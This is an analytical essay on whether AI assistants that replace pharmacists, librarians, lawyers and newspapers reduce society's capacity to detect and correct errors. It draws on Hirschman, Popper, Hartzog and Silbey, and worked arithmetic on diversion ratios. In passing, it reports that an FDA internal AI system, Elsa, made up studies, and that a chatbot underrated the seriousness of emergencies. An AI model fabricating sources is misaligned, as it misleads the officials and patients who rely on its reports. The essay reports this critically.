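# AI assistants as substitutes for libraries, professional advisers and edited news, and the effect on how society catches its errors

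## What libraries, professional advisers and editors check, and what it means to replace them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about symptoms, contracts, homework and the day's events, and some of those questions would once have gone to a doctor, lawyer, librarian or newspaper. Libraries, the professions and edited newspapers are human-checked institutions, meaning that their answers pass through people with a duty to check them.

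When librarians, professional advisers and editors check information, they help more people than the one who asked. A pharmacist who finds a mistake in a dosage table can get the table changed, which makes other patients safer. So a person might get an equally good answer from an assistant while everyone else loses a little of that protection. A society's error-correcting capacity is the share of important errors that it detects, corrects and makes known to the people they misled, within a stated time. Whether assistants raise or lower this capacity depends partly on what the older institutions actually do, which is easy to romanticise.

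### How each institution catches errors

Most of a library's checking happens before anybody asks a question. The Reference and User Services Association is the American professional body for reference librarians. Its *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which its board approved in September 2025, lists accuracy, authority, currency and reliability among the criteria for choosing reference works. Librarians also consult reviews and periodically weed the collection.

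Librarians also conduct a reference interview, a conversation to work out what the person actually needs. Under RUSA's draft *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), they should restate the question, ask whether they have understood it, and look for misspellings and factual errors in it. The last check matters because a good search based on a mistaken premise finds good sources for the wrong thing. Librarians do not vouch for medical or tax advice; they refer people to someone who can. All of this is a standard to aim for, and practice at a busy desk probably falls short of it.

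Doctors, lawyers and pharmacists are accountable for the advice itself. They owe clients a duty of care, so a court can make them pay damages if careless advice causes harm. A licensing body can also stop them practising. They keep records, so the next doctor can see what the last one prescribed and question it. A patient can also take the same symptoms to another doctor for a second opinion. Lawyers face harsher scrutiny, because the other side's lawyer is paid to find their mistakes.

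A second opinion is most useful when it is an independent check, meaning that the checker's mistakes do not come from the same source as the mistakes in the claim. Hospitals have studied such checks closely for dangerous drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, describes a pharmacist who calculates a chemotherapy dose and a nurse who recalculates it without seeing the pharmacist's result. If such a check catches 95% of errors, as it did in two of the studies ISMP collected, it reduces an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200.

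Checks missed many errors in two simulations. In one, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. In the other, double checking caught every wrong vial but only a third of the dosing errors, compared with 9% for a single check. ISMP traces many failures to deference, habit and the belief that someone else will catch the mistake. It also says a colleague will rarely repeat a slip that starts in one person's head, but a confusing label or another problem in their surroundings can mislead both people. Such correlated errors are also a concern when one AI system checks another. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together rather than independently.

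Before a newspaper runs a story, an editor asks the reporter how she knows a claim is true and whether anyone else confirms it. After publication, every reader can see the claim, including the few who know better and the people the story is about, who have every reason to complain if it is wrong. The paper can then print a correction and amend the article. The correction often won't reach people who read the first version and never went back to it, but it leaves a record that other reporters can find.

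### Four steps, and one wrong claim on two routes

Put side by side, these arrangements do the same job in four steps.

1. Reach: the claim comes before someone able to check it.
2. Detection: that person notices the error.
3. Correction: someone puts it right.
4. Notice: the correction gets to the people the claim misled.

An error has to pass all four steps to be corrected, so the shares multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 important errors. Half of them reach a checker, who detects 300 of the 500. Someone corrects 240 of those, and in 60 cases the correction reaches most of the misled people within a year. Error-correcting capacity is then 6%. If half as many errors reach a checker and nothing else changes, it drops to 3%, even though no pharmacist or editor has become worse at the job. The 95% in the hospital studies measures only detection.

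Suppose a popular health website publishes the false claim that people can safely take a certain heart tablet with a certain antacid. The antacid stops the gut from absorbing much of the tablet.

A man who has read the page goes to buy the antacid and mentions the tablet to his pharmacist. She looks at his record and remembers two other customers whose doctors raised their dose soon after they started the same antacid. She tells him to keep the two medicines apart and rings his doctor. This helps one man, but she also files a report with a public register. Staff at the regulator match it with reports from other towns, investigate, and have the manufacturer change the leaflet. The website then corrects its page, and other pharmacists start warning their customers.

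Now suppose he stays at home and asks an assistant. It might repeat the website's claim, in which case nobody notices the error. Or it might answer correctly, perhaps faster and more clearly than the pharmacist would have, and he keeps the medicines apart. The outcome is just as good for him, but the website is still wrong, and its other readers are still taking the two together. The company that runs the assistant may store the chat, and could in principle look for patterns across many chats, but regulators and pharmacists learn nothing unless the company tells them.

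The contrast is real but easy to overstate. A busy pharmacist may also fix the one case and file nothing. Library conversations are private too. Under RUSA's draft guidelines, staff should not share identifiable transcripts outside the organisation. And the man at home could report the problem himself, since the American register, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, takes reports from consumers as well as from industry and health workers. The US drug regulator, the FDA, runs the register and lets anyone search it. But he has little reason to report the problem, since nothing bad happened to him.

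Someone also has to investigate the reports in a register. The FDA warns that they are unverified, often duplicated or incomplete, and useless for working out how common a problem is.

A Canadian case followed a route close to the pharmacist's. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, received a report of harm to a patient that may have come from mixing a common laxative, polyethylene glycol, with a starch-based thickener. Thickeners help people who have trouble swallowing keep liquid out of their lungs, and the laxative can make the thickened drink thin again. The organisation published a bulletin in August 2019. ISMP Canada's *What Have You Observed in Practice?* (2019) records that practitioners across the country had written in by December. Several described the same thinning and found that drinks made with xanthan gum thickeners stayed thick, although one reported inconsistent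 results even with those. Health Canada, the national regulator, had found a similar signal and was working with manufacturers. A British government notice, *Polyethylene glycol (PEG) laxatives and starch-based thickeners*, later repeated the warning, citing the Canadian bulletin and a single case report.

So one incident led to warnings in two countries, and people who had never met the patient tested and refined the claim along the way. This shows how well public reporting can work. But Health Canada's *Health Product InfoWatch* (2019) cites a 2016 medical journal article describing the interaction. The interaction had therefore been detected three years before the bulletin, and the delay was in notifying people.

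### Replacing an adviser, adding to one, or asking for the first time

We can't tell from this how often the man at home would otherwise have gone to the pharmacist. If he would have gone, he is substituting the assistant for the pharmacist. If the assistant's answer sends him to a pharmacist he would not otherwise have visited, the assistant is a complement, meaning that its use raises the use of another service. If he would otherwise have taken the antacid without asking anyone, his use of the assistant is wholly new and does not reduce the use of any institution.

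Transport planners also want to know how many users of a new bus route or cycle lane would otherwise have driven and how many would have stayed at home. RAND Europe's *Bus fare and journey time elasticities and diversion factors for transport* defines a diversion factor as the proportion of new traffic on one mode that would otherwise have used another mode or not travelled. The equivalent for assistants is the diversion ratio, the share of all uses of the new service that would otherwise have gone to the old one.

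Suppose people put 100 medicine questions to an assistant. Without it, 20 would have gone to a pharmacist, 30 to a search engine and 50 to nobody. The diversion ratio from pharmacists is 20 in 100, or 0.2. If the assistant also persuades 5 people to see a pharmacist when they would otherwise have asked nobody, pharmacists lose 15 questions on balance.

This number is a share of the assistant's uses, not of the pharmacist's, so it doesn't show how much the pharmacy has lost. A loss of 20 questions is 1% for a pharmacy that used to answer 2,000 and 80% for one that used to answer 25. The number also depends on what people would have done without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly. Surveys and natural experiments give estimates of varying quality.

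Errors can still reach a checker even if many people stop consulting one. If many people hold the same wrong belief, only one of them needs to bring it to a pharmacist. Suppose 100 people have read the website and each independently has a 50% chance of asking a pharmacist. At least one is practically certain to ask. If each person's chance falls to 5%, the probability that at least one asks is still above 99%. But if only three people are taking this pair of medicines, the same fall reduces that probability from 88% to 14%. On this simple model, substitution mainly reduces the detection of rare errors, which are also the ones that a regulator is least likely to find by other means. Common errors may also be missed, since the pharmacist in the example became suspicious only because she had seen two earlier cases, and with fewer visits she would have had less to notice.

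### Why institutions need to correct themselves

The worry about lost visits rests on an older idea, that reliable knowledge comes more from how people organise criticism than from how clever or honest any of them is. The philosopher Karl Popper made the case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In a passage reproduced in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he attributes objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". Even if a scientist is quite sure of a theory, colleagues will criticise it. Their tests have to be public, meaning that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat them.

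Popper imagined a scientist in the position of Robinson Crusoe, well trained and well equipped but alone on an island. As Jarvie (2023) retells it in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, Crusoe could go on observing and theorising, but with nobody to explain himself to and nobody to object, his work would soon be no better than soothsaying. Popper took a similar view of government. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He granted that majorities are often wrong, but elections give them a way to undo their mistakes.

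The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought a similar argument to a wide audience in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He uses the term "self-correcting mechanism", and one of his examples, described in Johnson's *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"* (2025), contrasts the US Constitution with the Bible. The Constitution's opening words present it as written by people, and it contains a procedure for amending it. A text that believers take to be the word of God has no such procedure, so scholars have to stretch its interpretation instead. Harari also says that truth tends to lose "in a completely free information fight" and that the mechanisms which help it are costly, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*. Somebody has to pay for the pharmacist's afternoon of paperwork, and customers who never come in don't contribute.

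One objection is that institutions correct themselves slowly and that the people who run them protect their own position. A blog essay, *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, accepts that self-correction is better than the alternative but argues that Harari overestimates how fast and how well it works. The three-year gap between the Canadian journal article and the bulletin supports this argument, as does a more recent American case. Based on reports from April to June 2025, the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists a possible interaction in which the antidepressant venlafaxine causes false positives on a diagnostic scan. In March 2026 the agency was still evaluating whether to act.

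Jarvie's deeper complaint is that Popper modelled science on a seminar with Socrates, where anyone may speak and only arguments count, and left out the factions, the money and the deference to seniority. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientific institutions were inevitably hierarchical and run by the old. If he is right, some errors survive because the people with the standing to correct them are the people who made them. Jarvie still agrees with Popper that open criticism is valuable, which seems sensible. Slowness and self-protection are reasons to expect less from the old institutions, but they do not show that a replacement would do better. That depends on who can see the replacement's errors and what happens when someone sees them.

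Johnson, a technical writer, thinks AI companies already have a self-correcting mechanism, because they release new versions often and listen to complaints. When users disliked the colder manner of GPT-5, OpenAI restored some warmth in the next version. This feedback loop works, but only on problems that users can notice. Users can tell when a chatbot has turned cold, but the man with the heart tablet would not have known to complain if the assistant had wrongly told him the antacid was fine.

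Opinions differ on the effect of replacing them. One view is that convenience draws people away from the places where checking is shared, so errors last longer even when individual answers improve. Another is that assistants mostly serve people who had no adviser before, so they provide a good deal of help with little loss of checking. A third is that AI can do the checking itself, at a scale that pharmacists, librarians and editors never could.

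## The case that convenience weakens shared checking

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the free press. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, says they attribute most of this damage to AI working as its makers intended rather than to misuse.

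Their article is largely about AI inside courts, universities and newsrooms, and less about people at home who ask an assistant instead of their pharmacist. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is a better guide to that case, because it explains how a service can stay bad when its most demanding customers can go elsewhere.

### Institutions as shared rules

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the norms and values, or "rules of the game", that people in a field such as medicine or education take for granted. A hospital or a newspaper is an organisation, which puts those norms into practice. So the institution of journalism includes the expectation that newspapers correct their mistakes, and a newspaper that stops publishing corrections loses legitimacy.

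This usage is narrower than the everyday one, but it helps here because an organisation can continue after its members stop following its norms. A newspaper could keep its name and website for years after its reporters had stopped ringing people to check facts.

Hartzog and Silbey think institutions work because they have a purpose, a hierarchy in which someone is responsible for each decision, expertise that older members pass on, and enough independence to resist outside pressure. Institutions can also change and survive. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects and premature birth once the vaccine had succeeded. To change like this, an institution needs people inside it who notice that the old rules no longer fit and persuade the others.

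### Expertise, decisions and isolation

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI's affordances, meaning the uses its design encourages, include leaving expertise to the machine, skipping deliberation and doing without other people.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that handing expert work to AI does harm whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose a hospital hands its dose calculations to an AI system. If the system is right, the pharmacists get less practice and have less know-how to pass on to their successors. If it is wrong, somebody has to spend time finding and fixing the mistake, or the mistake reaches a patient. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to defend now that AI systems produce new research results. But their argument doesn't need that claim, and the loss of practice and know-how gets worse as the systems improve.

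The first half also holds only if staff don't spend the time they save on harder cases, which would give them practice of another kind. One of the article's own examples is evidence against it. FDA employees said that the agency's internal AI system, Elsa, made up studies, so they still knew enough to notice. Hartzog and Silbey could fairly reply that these employees learned their trade before Elsa arrived, and that the real test is whether their successors would notice.

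In their terms, AI short-circuits a decision when it removes the points at which people would have reflected or objected. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 in back taxes. An AI system produced the figure, and the tax office can't say exactly how, but assumes the system doesn't make calculation errors. The taxpayer can't point to a mistake in reasoning that nobody can show her. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile attack. Petrov was an independent check because his doubts didn't come from the equipment that had failed.

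Some researchers think good design can preserve such checks. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey cite, would allow AI in a bureaucracy only if a human remains clearly accountable and staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken these safeguards. That seems plausible, given how often habit and deference undermine double checks in hospitals, but it is a prediction about behaviour and may not hold in every workplace.

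Their last charge is that AI isolates people. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that makes more work for whoever gets it. 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. They also use the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of generalised reciprocity, which means doing a favour for a stranger in the expectation that some other stranger will do one for you. They fear that people will lose this habit if they buy things through an AI agent instead of talking to the grocer or the pharmacist. Error reporting depends on the habit more than they mention, because a pharmacist who fills in a form for a public register is doing a favour for patients she will never meet.

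### The Nigerian railway

Hirschman started with the two things customers can do when a service gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving is easy if there is an alternative, while complaining takes time and may achieve nothing. Economists had mostly trusted exit to correct the problem, on the theory that a firm that loses customers loses money and then improves.

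Nigeria's state railway did not improve its service, even as it lost freight to lorries. Farmers in the north of the country grew peanuts some 800 miles from the ports, and a bulky crop travelling that far should have been ideal freight for a train, but shippers sent it by lorry. The railway's managers could tolerate the lost revenue because they expected the treasury to replace it. The shippers who minded the bad service most, and would have complained most forcefully, were the first to switch. Hirschman concluded that competition had made the railway less likely to reform, because customers with no alternative would have raised an outcry that managers and ministers couldn't ignore.

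When customers leave a service, how far complaints fall depends on which customers leave. Suppose a railway has 1,000 customers. In a given year, 100 demanding ones each have a 30% chance of complaining and the other 900 each have a 1% chance, so the managers can expect 39 complaints. If the 100 demanding customers leave, the expected number falls to 9, so losing a tenth of the customers removes more than three-quarters of the complaints. If 100 of the quiet customers leave instead, the expected number falls only to 38.

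The trap requires several conditions to hold at once. The people who leave must include those who would have criticized the service, and their criticism must have been improving it for everyone else. Managers must be able to ignore the lost income. Leaving must also end the criticism, which it doesn't always do. Hirschman noted that parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society that the public schools educate, so they may continue to care how good those schools are.

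Voice also has to include more than complaints for the idea to apply to advice. The man with the heart tablet had no complaint, but his pharmacist still learned something from him.

### Libraries, health services and newspapers

Taxes fund a public library, and nobody pays per question, so its managers can ignore lost visits in the short run, as the railway's managers ignored lost customers. But readers were never the main source of correction in a library, and when they stop asking questions, librarians mainly lose a sense of what the collection lacks. A council that sees fewer visitors may eventually cut the library's budget, whereas the railway stayed open despite its poor service.

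A tax-funded health service is a closer match. A clinic with a long waiting list might be glad of fewer visits, although doctors who earn a fee for each visit notice the loss. Patients can't leave altogether, because an assistant can't take blood or remove an appendix. They are more likely to take their small questions elsewhere and come back with the large ones, perhaps better informed and harder to dismiss, so voice might get stronger on serious matters. But pharmacists come across problems like the antacid through small questions.

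Hirschman's trap fits newspapers least well. A paper that lives on subscriptions and advertising loses income when readers leave, which in theory should push its editor to improve it. But that helps only if readers left over something the editor can fix. If they left because an assistant summarises the news for free, more accurate reporting may not win them back, and the editor will probably have to cut the staff who do the checking. This also reduces the capacity to correct errors, but the cause is too little money rather than the lack of criticism that hurt the railway. The most demanding readers, such as those who write in about a wrong figure, may well be the last to cancel, not the first.

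Assistants also differ from lorries in that they can write letters of complaint, which complicates the analogy. Hartzog and Silbey grant that AI helps people churn out grievances, but they doubt that this solves anything unless people also work together. Complaints that are easy to write are also a problem for whoever has to read them. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* describes newspapers swamped with AI-written letters and courts with AI-written filings, many from people representing themselves. Newspapers and courts used to rely on the effort of writing to keep the numbers down.

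Suppose an editor used to get 20 letters a day, read them all and found 4 that pointed out real errors. Now she gets 400, of which 8 point out real errors, and she has time to read 40 picked at random. On average she will find fewer than one of the 8. Readers are reporting twice as many errors as before, but the paper is correcting fewer. She could use AI to sort the letters, but the result would depend largely on how well it sorts them.

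### Handing over the reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, raises a further worry that would remain even if assistants were nearly always right. It rests on a distinction between two kinds of justification. A belief has reflective justification if the person who holds it understands the reasons for it. It has reliabilist justification if it comes from a source that is usually right, whether or not the believer knows why. A pharmacist who understands how the antacid stops the gut from absorbing the tablet has reflective justification for believing that it does, while her customer, who takes her word for it, has reliabilist justification.

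Hila argues that a community needs both reliance on trustworthy sources and reflective justification, which requires understanding the reasons for a claim. Hila uses the term "collective justification" for the way the two are spread across a community. Most people have to rely on trustworthy sources most of the time, because nobody can work everything out alone. But on this theory only reflective justification produces knowledge, so somebody has to understand the reasons. In Hila's view, people have a duty to understand the grounds for claims in their own field and, where they can't, to keep testing whether their sources deserve trust.

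According to this argument, language models reliably pass on claims that other people have already worked out the reasons for. The more reliable the models are, the less anyone gains by working through those reasons. People who stop doing so still end up with mostly true beliefs. But fewer and fewer people can explain why those beliefs are true, and those who can't become worse at their professional and civic duties. As in economists' models of knowledge collapse, this happens without any particular person making a mistake.

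An obvious objection is that most people never knew the reasons behind the advice they followed. A customer who used to trust the pharmacist and now trusts an assistant has swapped one reliable source for another, and the community knows as many of the reasons as before. The argument applies when the person relying on the assistant is someone others rely on, such as a pharmacist or an editor, or a student who would have become one, so it mainly concerns checkers and how they learn. An assistant will also give its reasons if asked, so someone who wants to understand can learn more than before.

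Hila's premise that models only transmit what people have already justified also looks doubtful now that AI systems produce research results of their own. But even if the premise is wrong, the community still can't tell when reasons are bad if nobody can follow them, whether they came from a person or an AI system.

### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a response to Hartzog and Silbey with drafting help from Claude. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract. Perlman complains that they never say what AI is supposed to be worse than. He argues that they seem to compare it with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work, and so overstate some risks and miss some benefits. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, quotes Perlman's example of people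 who can't get a lawyer, for whom the realistic alternative to imperfect AI help is no help.

Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". This somewhat weakens their case, since an assistant has less checking to destroy if pharmacists are already too busy to file reports. Still, Perlman's point is stronger for the person with the question than for everybody else. Someone with no lawyer is better off with an assistant, but that doesn't tell us how assistants affect the way courts find their mistakes.

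Horwitz is more sympathetic but doubts that AI is the cause. He calls it an accelerant of a decline that was already under way. In his example, from 2020, *New York Times* reporters objected to the conduct of James Bennet, who ran the opinion pages, and the publisher gave way to them and later fired him. Horwitz thinks a healthy newspaper would have told the reporters to mind their own business. Readers can disagree with him about Bennet and still accept that respect for roles and hierarchy was fading before chatbots arrived.

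*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) supports a similar history, in which institutional life had already thinned out and AI systems inherit the problem because the web text they learn from rarely spells out who is responsible for what. The researchers examined a model's internal representations and found that it could recognise civic reasoning but leaned by default towards individual independence. This is evidence about a model, not about whether its users become any less likely to report an error.

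Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, admires the article but thinks it claims too much in one respect. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the critique applies to current approaches to AI and asks for the word "Generative" in the article's title. The remedies are another weakness. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the gap between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its modest prescriptions. The article recommends local action and bright-line rules, such as bans on facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, but neither ban would affect a man asking an assistant about an antacid.

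*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) is more hopeful. It accepts that AI competes with institutions by making judgment abundant, but argues that legitimate judgment remains scarce and that societies should redesign their institutions to supply it. One proposal is a shared public system for recording where an institution's documents came from. If it worked, people could trace an error in an AI-written leaflet back to its source, which they can't do with a private chat.

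Hartzog and Silbey describe ways in which AI could weaken institutions, and most of these are believable. The most serious gap in their argument is that they don't estimate how fast this happens or how much it matters compared with everything else going on. They write that an institution which deploys AI immediately acquires a half-life, but they don't say whether it is closer to five years, which would be an emergency, or five hundred, which would matter little. Horwitz suggests reading them as arguing for precaution, on the ground that the loss would be catastrophic and irreversible. But precaution would also harm people without lawyers, and it is hard to say whether that harm is justified without some idea of the odds. The abstract that Hartzog and Silbey revised in June 2026, months after Perlman's response, still contains the phrase "death sentence".

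### What the view predicts

If convenience weakens shared checking, a good share of assistant users must be people who would otherwise have gone to a pharmacist, a librarian or a newspaper. People who used to ask awkward questions and send in corrections should also be overrepresented among those who leave. The second prediction matters more, as the railway arithmetic shows, and counting visits won't test it.

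If convenience weakens shared checking, errors should last longer. The effect should be clearest for rare errors and in places where the use of assistants grew fastest. It should also appear as a break in the trend, because a steady decline since the 1990s would fit Horwitz's burning house just as well. Professionals who trained with AI should be worse at catching a planted mistake without it than their older colleagues were at the same stage.

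This could happen even as assistants' answers improve, so a high score on a test of medical questions doesn't refute the view. If pharmacists and readers kept making as many useful reports, or more, despite fewer visits, that would count heavily against it. A fall in reports would be harder to interpret, because assistants might be preventing the harm that people used to report. To tell whether reports fell because of less harm or weaker checking, someone would have to measure how long known errors stay in circulation.

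## The case that assistants serve people who had no adviser

Robert Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and wrote *A Giant Leap*, a book about AI in health care. He accepts that relying on chatbots may harm some patients, but he calls the status quo dangerous too. In Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here*, he asks, "without it, what would you have done?"

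His own answer, in a *New York Times* article that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), is that the alternative is often "either bad or nothing". Perlman made a similar point about people who can't get a lawyer. If most people who ask an assistant would otherwise have asked nobody, they gain some advice, and pharmacists and lawyers lose hardly any visits. In that case, convenience can't have weakened shared checking by much.

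"Bad" and "nothing" have different consequences for checking, though. The same article describes Wendy Goldberg, a retired lawyer of 79 who asked her doctor how much protein she should eat to protect her bones. The doctor told her to stop smoking, which she doesn't do, and to eat "adequate protein". ChatGPT gave her a daily figure in grams within seconds. But Goldberg had a doctor. If patients like her stop sending in their questions, doctors learn less about what worries their patients, and that loss can't arise with someone who never had a doctor. (On this occasion the doctor did at least get a complaint, since Goldberg wrote back to say that ChatGPT was more informative.)

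Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID under President Biden, makes a separate argument based on convenience. He told Axios that it is absurd to expect these tools to match a physician when they are so much more convenient. That is a fair defence of the patient's choice, but it applies equally to patients who could have seen a doctor, and they are the ones who skip a visit when they use an assistant instead.

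Wachter himself wants AI to take over some of doctors' work. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he asks what should happen if seeing a human costs $500 and means waiting a month, while the AI is free and available now. He would let AI manage conditions like high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection, much as nurse practitioners took on work doctors used to do, and keep doctors for complex or distressing cases.

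### How many people go without

Americans accused of a crime get a lawyer if they can't afford one, but they generally have no such right in a civil case, even one in which they could lose their home (Legal Services Corporation, 2022). Congress created the Legal Services Corporation in 1974 to fund free legal help for people on low incomes. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The organisations it funds turn away close to two million eligible applicants, about half of those who apply. To qualify in 2026, a family of four can have an income of at most $41,250, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*.

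The 92% comes from a 2021 survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, for the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022). The survey predates ChatGPT, so assistants can't have caused the gap. The figure includes people who got some help but needed more, so the share who had nobody to ask must be smaller.

*Understanding financial advice market*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reports that only around 9% of consumers, or 4.6 million people, take financial advice. The typical client has £250,000 in assets and brings the firm £2,000 in revenue, which suggests why advisers don't compete for people with small savings. More people use free help. Financial Planning Today's *3 in 5 savers holding too much cash says FCA* puts the use of government-backed guidance services such as MoneyHelper at 17%.

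The FCA also uses its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), based on 17,950 interviews, to estimate how many people go without advice they may need. Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need* reports the figure as 15.8 million adults, or 29%, up from 25% in 2017. The test of need is broad, since having £10,000 to invest is enough to meet it, whether or not the person wants advice.

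The figures for medicine are less precise. The *New York Times* article mentions waits of months for a specialist and bills of hundreds of dollars a visit, and Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* mentions waiting lists of years in some specialties, but neither gives the number of patients affected. Wachter cites a study which found that primary care doctors would need 27 hours a day to provide all the care they are supposed to. The number of people without a doctor may also soon grow. Nicole Lamoureaux, who runs the American association of free clinics, told TechTarget that she expects more people to be uninsured now that some insurance subsidies have lapsed.

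In "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a commentary published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026, Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA's medical school, agrees that chatbots make mistakes. But he thinks warnings about those mistakes are incomplete, because they don't explain why patients want the chatbots. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes the commentary: "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available." In the interview that follows, he blames 15-minute appointments, telephone menus and practices that offer a worried caller an appointment in a week's time.

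The evidence only partly supports Shpiner. In a poll that the same article cites, about one in five people said they used AI because they couldn't get an appointment or had no regular doctor, and a similar share gave cost as a reason. Larger shares wanted quick answers, privacy or information before a visit. People preparing for a visit already have a doctor to see, though Shpiner could reply that people want quick answers from a chatbot because doctors are slow to answer.

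### The break-even share

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people make the right decision 90% of the time with a professional's advice, 70% with an assistant's and 40% when they guess. Of 100 people who ask the assistant, 20 would otherwise have seen a professional and 80 would have guessed. They make 70 right decisions with the assistant, compared with the 50 they would have made without it (18 in the first group and 32 in the second).

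Now suppose that 90 of the hundred would have seen a professional. They would have made 81 right decisions and the ten guessers another 4, for a total of 85. With the assistant, the hundred still make only 70, so this time it does harm.

A person who switches from a professional to the assistant loses 20 percentage points, and a person who switches from guessing gains 30. The losses and gains cancel when 60 of every 100 users would otherwise have seen a professional, because 60 times 20 equals 40 times 30. In general, this break-even diversion ratio is the assistant's lead over guessing divided by the professional's lead over guessing, here 30 divided by 50, or 60%.

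The result is sensitive to all three accuracy figures. An assistant that is right 80% of the time raises the break-even share to 80%, and one more accurate than the professional leaves everybody better off, so Wachter's argument gets stronger as the models improve. Delay also favours the assistant. If a third of the professional's right answers come too late to help, the professional's effective accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and the assistant serves every user better.

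But few people with no doctor just guess, because they can use a search engine. If searching gives the right decision 60% of the time, the break-even share falls from 60% to a third. One trial suggests that searching may compare even better with assistants than that. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes the trial, in which members of the public consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. The participants identified the condition about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), adds that this was no better than a control group that used a search engine. If that held in general, people with no doctor would gain nothing from an assistant, and every doctor's visit it replaced would be a loss.

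The trial's result probably doesn't hold for current models. OpenAI says the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since dealt with some of the problems. But part of the trouble was that people didn't know which symptoms to mention, and a more knowledgeable model doesn't fix that unless it also asks good questions. Wachter himself has made this criticism of the tools.

The arithmetic also gives every decision equal weight, although how well an assistant handles emergencies matters more than many correct answers about protein. In another study that Riddle describes, ChatGPT underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergencies, but Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, told Axios that the company's GPT-5 models refer nearly 99% of emergencies correctly.

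### Lost visits and other people

So far the calculation counts only the decisions of the people who ask. If 20 in a hundred would have seen a professional, the assistant adds 20 right decisions and removes 20 visits. Harm to other people would cancel that gain if each lost visit would have led, on average, to one right decision by somebody else. If 50 in a hundred would have seen a professional, the assistant adds only 5 right decisions and removes 50 visits, so the gain would be cancelled if one lost visit in ten would have led to a right decision by somebody else.

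Most visits help nobody else, since a pharmacist usually has nothing to report, but a rare visit can help many people. If one visit in a thousand leads to a corrected leaflet that spares a thousand people a mistake, the average is one person helped per visit. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies by field. Financial advice probably has less shared checking to lose than medicine does. The FCA found that advice firms review around 30% of their files on new advice and around 20% on ongoing advice, but a mistake found in one client's file may never become known outside the firm.

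An assistant can also affect other people when its user still sees a clinician. In Scientific American, a clinician describes having to spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice. If the appointment overruns, the next patients wait longer or get less time.

One good side effect of assistants is that they can give patients more voice, in Hirschman's terms. Michelle Martin, a professor of social work, told the *New York Times* that she had "checked out" of her health care because she felt that doctors dismissed her symptoms. ChatGPT gave her studies and terminology to bring to them. Cheryl Reed, a writer in rural Virginia, used it to work out that a heart drug, amiodarone, might be causing her abnormal blood results, and then to prepare a case for her doctor, who reluctantly let her stop taking it. The drug prevents a dangerous heart rhythm,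 so it isn't clear that this was the right decision, but the doctor heard about a suspected side effect and could question or report it.

An assistant's advice can also encourage people to leave professionals who disagree with it. A relative of a woman in hospital wanted her doctors to follow ChatGPT's advice and give her more fluids, although the doctors believed fluid was already building up in her lungs. When they refused, the family left to look for a hospital that would agree.

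### Who would have seen a professional

The share can be roughly estimated for law and finance if people with and without an adviser are equally likely to ask an assistant. Low-income Americans get adequate help with 8% of their civil legal problems. In Britain, 4.6 million people have financial advice and 15.8 million may need it but go without, so about 23% of the two groups combined have an adviser. Both figures are well below 60%, which favours Wachter's side.

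The assumption is doubtful, however. People with a financial adviser tend to be older and richer, and they may use assistants more or less than others. Some will also ask the assistant and still see the adviser.

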